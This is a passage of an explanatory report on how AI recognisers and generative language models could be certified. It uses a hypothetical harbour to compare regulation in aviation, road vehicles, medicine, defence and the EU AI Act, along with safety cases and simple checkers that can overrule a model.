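For recognisers, the strongest results come from systems that decide which cases a person should judge. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes software that learns from past cases at which confidence scores the AI is more reliable than a clinician. The software accepts the AI's reading at those scores and leaves the other cases to the clinician. On UK breast-screening records, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. The researchers calculated these results from stored readings, so they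 don't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the difficult cases.

Highlighting doubtful words can help people catch errors in text. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues coloured the parts of a language model's answer in which the model had low confidence. People using the model to shop for a car then spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. The colours would not help with a fabrication that the model writes with high confidence.

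Making people think first also helps them reject wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away, but they tended to dislike the designs that reduced this error most.

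Explanations alone have been less effective. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians, who diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 points. When clinicians were also shown which regions of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, the loss was 9.1 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that people who read a model's explanation of a written claim checked facts faster than people who read search results, and about as accurately overall, but trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Having the model argue both sides reduced this overreliance but did not clearly work better than search results. These findings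 give some support for showing the officer the manifest itself rather than the model's account of it.

Software can also do the searching, as in Farrow and colleagues' claim-by-claim check. But that check flagged many original answers as well as planted errors, and an officer who keeps finding flagged reports to be sound may stop reading the flags.

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions, including a warning and highlighted uncertainty, and found that they reduced reliance on bad advice but did not generally improve people's judgement of which advice to take. In the formula's terms, both $c$ and $r$ rose. Suppose that requiring the officer to write down an independent assessment before opening the report raises $c$ from 60 to 80 per cent and $r$ from 2 to 5 per cent. In clear weather, with 5 per cent of reports wrong, the error rate after review rises from 3.9 to about 5.8 per cent,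 which is worse than no review. In fog, with 38 per cent wrong, it falls from about 16 to 11 per cent. On these figures, the harbour should apply the rule only in fog, unless a missed hazard is so much worse than a needless delay that the extra caution is justified all year.

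## What certification requires of each kind of system

Certification is a formal decision by a regulator or an approved body that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The maker of an aircraft or a medical device usually has to convince a regulator before anyone may use the product, whereas the harbour authority can make its own rules for its officer. IALA publishes guidance for traffic centres but does not issue certificates, so a harbour board that wanted to certify its two components would have to borrow a method from another sector.

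### Aviation

Airliner software receives a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how much engineers must review and test, and at the higher levels they must trace every line of code to a requirement. The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to a whole aircraft system, and developers have never had to demonstrate a failure rate for the software in it.

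This method doesn't work for a trained model, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a requirement. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint standard for such models since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes a "performance-based approach" in which safety depends on how well the model performs and how much error is acceptable. Measured error rates would therefore become part of the evidence for certifying aircraft software. A recogniser that misses 2 per cent of aircraft could count as correct if its requirements allow 3 per cent.

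The draft covers only models that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before use. It goes no higher than level C, which is for failures that burden the crew or cause discomfort or minor injuries, and roughly equivalent levels for ground-based air traffic systems. The harbour's recogniser was trained in a way the draft covers, but a false "channel clear" could lead to a fatal collision, which would probably put it above level C. The draft excludes the language model because of how it was trained. The first stage of its training resembles learning from labelled examples, but developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, which the draft leaves for a second issue.

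SAE and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026. The first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the corresponding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as its response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA plans to add generative systems later. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list this proposal at the end of May, and a September paper by EASA (2026) for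 Asian and Pacific regulators mentions only the first.

EASA develops its ideas in non-binding concept papers. It released the latest, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The announcement by EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present among the additions, but not language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper brings large language models into scope and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their job may be. None of the other sources reports this, so it needs checking against the final text.

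According to the same post, instead of tracing code to requirements, the developer would declare the conditions the model is built for, show that the training data represent them, and show that the model performs well on new cases within them. If a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also collect evidence by running a system in the background without letting anyone act on its output, which would suit the harbour well.

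Regulators require less of a system when something else verifies its output. EASA says a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". An officer who skims a report does not fully verify it, and EASA warns that placing a person in the loop isn't enough.

The first approvals are likely to go to recognisers and similar narrow systems. Dubois expected runway overrun alerting to be approved first, followed by software that detects other aircraft (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

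### Road vehicles

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls, as in the Tesla case. Three voluntary documents describe the evidence a careful developer would have beforehand.

ISO 21448, the source of the term "triggering condition", requires developers to choose an acceptance criterion, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and turn it into a validation target, such as a number of test hours without the dangerous behaviour. The standard doesn't specify the number. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to a vehicle's AI components, with requirements for their data, testing and safety argument. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to Tesla's supervised system. It requires developers to produce a safety case and keep measuring whether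 the assumptions in it hold on the road, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

None of the three rules out a generator. A vision-language model that describes the road would have to meet the same general requirements as a detector. But their methods suit components with labelled inputs and a list of possible wrong outputs, and are of little use for finding invented sentences.

The EU's regulation on automated driving systems (2022/1426) gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running continuously.

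### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices with AI by 2025, most of which work on medical images. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that did not exclude generators. The FDA asked developers to report performance with confidence intervals, break it down by patient group and keep test data separate from training data.

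Many generators may never reach that stage, because US law exempts some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
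4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

A recogniser that reads scans fails the first condition and always counts as a device. A language model that reads the same patient's notes and suggests a treatment can meet all four, and its maker then does not have to give the FDA any evidence of how often it fabricates. The exemption relies on the fourth condition, that doctors can check the basis for a recommendation. If they rarely do, the exemption removes a test without replacing it with an effective check. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law further, saying it would generally not enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate.

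The FDA said in 2023 that it had authorised no device that used generative AI or ran on a large language model. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it had still authorised no such device for mental health use. Its public list of AI devices does not reliably show whether it has authorised any for other uses, because the list was not designed to identify language models. In 2025 the agency was still looking for a way to tag them.

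### Defence

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests of weapons, including against an adversary who adapts. If a system's behaviour changes after testing, for instance because it has learned from new data, testers must evaluate it again. The directive sets no error rate and does not distinguish recognisers from generators.

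The best-known US policy on military AI distinguishes weapons from other systems. It covers a recogniser that finds targets for a missile's operator, but a chatbot that summarises a ship's manifest is not part of a weapon. The policy therefore does not clearly cover the kind of system that produced the false report about the Chinese ship. A Pentagon manual of December 2024 on operational testing (DoDM 5000.101) covers AI-enabled systems in general, though it applies mainly to large acquisition programmes.

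Since then the Pentagon has made testing harder. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests to 46 people, about half its former size. His AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Checking 3,000 reports at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people. That would use up roughly the whole 30 days, and the next model would need the same check.

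The UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, so it covers software that writes reports as well as weapons. Each main organisation in the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. British defence equipment also needs a safety case, so a project has to argue that its error rate is acceptable even though nobody has set an acceptable rate for it.

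### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act (2024) requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Article 15 applies to the system regardless of the model inside it, so it would treat the harbour's recogniser and its language model alike. Unless technical standards specify which fabrication rate to use, a provider could satisfy the wording with any of the three, which have different denominators.

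The duty might not apply to the harbour at all, because the Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a harbour system that the port authority shared with the navy would not qualify.

High-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Aviation is handled separately, because Article 108 leaves the requirements to be taken into account in EASA's rules.

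| Sector | Evidence on error | Recognisers | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Performance in declared conditions, with more evidence for more dangerous failures | Draft rules, and a draft standard up to level C | Outside the draft standard; EASA plans to add them |
| Road vehicles | A target that the developer chooses and defends | Covered | Not excluded, but little guidance on fabrication |
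| Medicine (US) | Performance on separate data, with confidence intervals | Covered when they read images | Covered as devices, but some are exempt |
| Defence | Realistic tests, with no general target | Covered | US directive covers them only in weapons; UK policy covers them generally |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared to users | Covered if high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest | The same |

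The draft aviation standard comes closest to addressing whether one component's error rate can stand in for another's. Its unit of approval is the "ML constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and their data processing that engineers assess as a whole. If the standard covered generators, the harbour could treat the recogniser and the language model as one constituent and measure the share of wrong reports, or treat them as two and test each separately. It could not test only the recogniser and apply the result to the language model.

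### A target rate shown by test

The simplest route these sectors share is to fix a rate in advance and test whether the system meets it. The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, followed a trial of this kind. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) set targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software clears. They measured 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could still have been below the target even though the estimate exceeded it.

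The harbour would have to decide which of these it wants. Suppose it requires 95 per cent confidence that the recogniser misses no more than 5 per cent of vessels in fog. A recogniser that missed 30 out of 600 would fail, although its measured miss rate is exactly 5 per cent. To pass, it could miss only about 20. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 3 per cent would pass about three times in four, so the supplier needs either a recogniser that is clearly better than the target or a much larger test.

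For the recogniser, this route fails when the tolerable rate is very low, or when a supplier's update or a new camera arrives before the harbour has collected enough data in fog. It can also work for the language model if the model only writes the standard report. The test of 3,000 reports described earlier would support a claim of at most one fabrication in about 900, but the certificate would have to exclude questions that officers type in.

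### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be "The harbour can use the recogniser in visibility above 500 metres". The author divides this into smaller claims, such as "The recogniser marks small boats in time", and supports each with a test, an analysis or a record. Unlike a target rate, a safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, and the author must state the assumptions that connect them. A critic can then dispute a particular step, for example by pointing out that the test contained no wooden boats.

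The best-known method for building one for machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the argument. Here they are for the harbour:

| Stage | Recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope: the model's job and the hazards it can contribute to | Mark vessels before they are within 600 metres of the entrance | Write the standard report from marks and documents |
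| 2. Safety requirements for the model | Miss at most 5 per cent of vessels in each band of visibility | State nothing without a source, and mention every dangerous cargo |
| 3. Data | Collect images of fog, darkness and small boats, and check the labels | The supplier chose the training text, and the harbour can't inspect it |
| 4. Learning | Record how the developers trained the model and why they chose it | The supplier has these records; the harbour controls only its instructions to the model |
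| 5. Verification | Run separate test images through each version | Have people check a new sample of reports for each version |
| 6. Deployment | Test it with the installed cameras, and watch for dirt and unfamiliar weather | Log inputs and outputs, and watch for supplier updates |

The case for the recogniser has evidence at every stage. If the fog test is small, good coverage of fog in the training data makes its result more believable. The case for the language model has gaps at stages 3 and 4, because the harbour bought a general model whose training it can't examine. That case therefore depends almost entirely on stage 5, which is the first route again. EASA's learning assurance would have the same problem, since it depends on showing that the training data were suitable. This would explain why a regulator might accept off-the-shelf language models only where little depends on them.

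Even a complete safety case can be worthless if its author starts from the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and owners had finished its safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed dangers it should have caught, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe. A fluent argument for the harbour could fail in the same way. The board's best protection is a reviewer who gains nothing from approval and looks for the vessel, weather or manifest that disproves each claim.

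### A simple checker that can overrule the model

The third route puts a simpler component in charge of a model that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, now describes the method for aircraft with complex functions.

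In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) apply the same thinking to generators, treating them as sources of proposals that a separate set of rules must accept or reject. Instructions in a prompt don't count as such rules, because nothing forces the model to follow them. They also separate structural constraints, such as the capacity of a warehouse, which a program can test exactly, from semantic ones, such as a preferred style. In the harbour, software can enforce the rule that the cargo in the report must appear in the manifest, but not the rule that the report must give a fair picture of the night.

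A checker can greatly strengthen a claim about error, but how much depends on the kind of checker. The failure rates of a system and its checker can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose the recogniser misses 30 per cent of vessels in fog and the harbour's radar misses 5 per cent. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same vessel 1.5 per cent of the time. But low wooden boats are hard for both to detect. Suppose these boats make up a fifth of the traffic, and the recogniser misses 90 per cent of them and the radar 25 per cent, while for other vessels the figures are 15 per cent and zero. The overall rates are still 30 and 5 per cent. If misses are independent within each group, both systems miss $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.25$, or 4.5 per cent, of all vessels, all of them low wooden boats. That is three times the rate found by multiplying the overall figures.

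In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way round this problem for checkers simple enough to be free of faults. Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails on a random case, and $q$ the probability that the checker contains any fault at all. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; p \times q.$$

If the checker is perfect, the pair never fails together. If it is imperfect, at worst it fails every time the model does, which happens with probability $p$. The probability that both fail is therefore at most $pq$, where $q$ is the probability that the checker is imperfect. Hard cases don't invalidate this multiplication, because a perfect checker is as reliable on them as on easy ones. The value of $q$ is a degree of belief based on reviews and proofs of the checker's code, and the evidence for it must be separate from the evidence for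 $p$.

This result doesn't help with radar, because radar is known to be imperfect, so $q$ is 1 and the formula gives no improvement on the recogniser's own rate. The harbour has to measure how often the camera and radar miss the same boats. No simple program could catch all the recogniser's misses from the camera image either, since a program that could would make the recogniser unnecessary. Keeping tankers out in fog until radar shows an empty channel still reduces the danger, but small boats that don't show on radar limit how much.

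A short program can check the cargo, last port and arrival time in each of the language model's reports against the documents. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that this program has no faults, and at most one report in 900 contains a fabrication, the chance that a report gets through with an invented cargo, port or time is at most one in 90,000. At three reports a day, that is at most about one such report every 82 years.

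The program can't catch fabrications about anything it doesn't compare, such as an invented radio call. If only 40 per cent of the fabrications concern the three items it checks, the other 60 per cent still reach the officer, and the overall limit improves only from one report in 900 to about one in 1,500. The harbour can add items to the program, but a program able to verify every possible sentence would have to interpret the documents at least as well as the model does. The alternative is to restrict the model to what the program can check.

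Any checker also needs a safe fallback. For the report, that could be a plain table of marks and manifest entries, which the officer can read without help. For the channel, holding ships outside is safe for an hour or two, but if the checker did this every foggy night, the shipping companies would soon press for it to be made less strict.

### Whether anyone can certify a generator yet

Cummings doubts that the methods are good enough. She calls for "a new science of testing and certification" for all connectionist AI, including recognisers, and says the US military has long wanted one but has made slow progress over the past twenty years. She would keep her proposed ban on generative AI in place until that science exists.

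Her argument is partly historical. Military drones were developed for 30 years before their first deployment in 1995, while engineers learned how the drones failed. Self-driving cars had four years of military research, and generative AI had none. By her count, generative AI reached the market within six years of the first paper on generative adversarial networks, an early type of generative model. Years of development are a rough measure of testing, since much of the work on drones went into airframes and radio links. Her point about who carries the risk is stronger. Robotaxi companies have partly tested their cars on the public, and she thinks states that accept this on the road could not justify it for weapons.

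She also gives a serious argument against her own position, which is that a ban could prevent the learning that would make it unnecessary. Neural networks mature only through contact with the real world, and developers did not know how common phantom braking was until cars were on the road. She proposes physical test ranges as the answer, but these suit vehicles and weapons better than a system that writes reports, because the difficult conditions for that system are in the documents it reads. The harbour can instead run its language model on real manifests in the background for a year at almost no risk.

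Her claim is too broad when applied to recognisers. The FDA could judge IDx-DR because the software had one task, worked on photographs that staff took in a standard way, and rejected pictures it couldn't read. Those features made the trial informative about later use. They would be harder to reproduce for a drone that looks for tanks in any weather.

People who think generators are certifiable want to give them the same features. A certified report writer for the harbour would use one frozen version of the model to produce one fixed report from documents only. Each entry would point to a line in a document, and a program would confirm that the line exists and contains the entry. Where the manifest is blank, the report would have to read "not stated". The officer could still question a chatbot, but on another screen and outside the certificate. Dai and colleagues add that each safeguard should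 have a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person to call. They propose a design but do not test it, and they quote Cummings's warning with approval, so their paper supports controls around a generator rather than confidence in one.

This design would probably satisfy the first and third routes for a task of modest severity. It would not satisfy Cummings's demand for prediction, because it limits how often false entries reach the officer but gives no way to predict which manifests will produce them. Regulators haven't required such prediction for recognisers, though, and IDx-DR's maker did not have to predict which patients the software would get wrong.

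A better objection is that the restrictions remove most of what makes a generator useful. If the report is a set of fields copied from documents, ordinary software could print it. The language model is still useful when manifests arrive as scanned letters, emails and forms in a dozen layouts, because it can find the cargo in all of them. But a manifest may list the previous voyage's cargo above the present one, and the model may copy the wrong line. The word is in the document, so the checker passes it, and the officer reads "grain" for a ship full of fertiliser. The model has misread the manifest without inventing anything, and the harbour can measure how often this happens as it would for the recogniser, by comparing the entries with known answers and counting the wrong ones.
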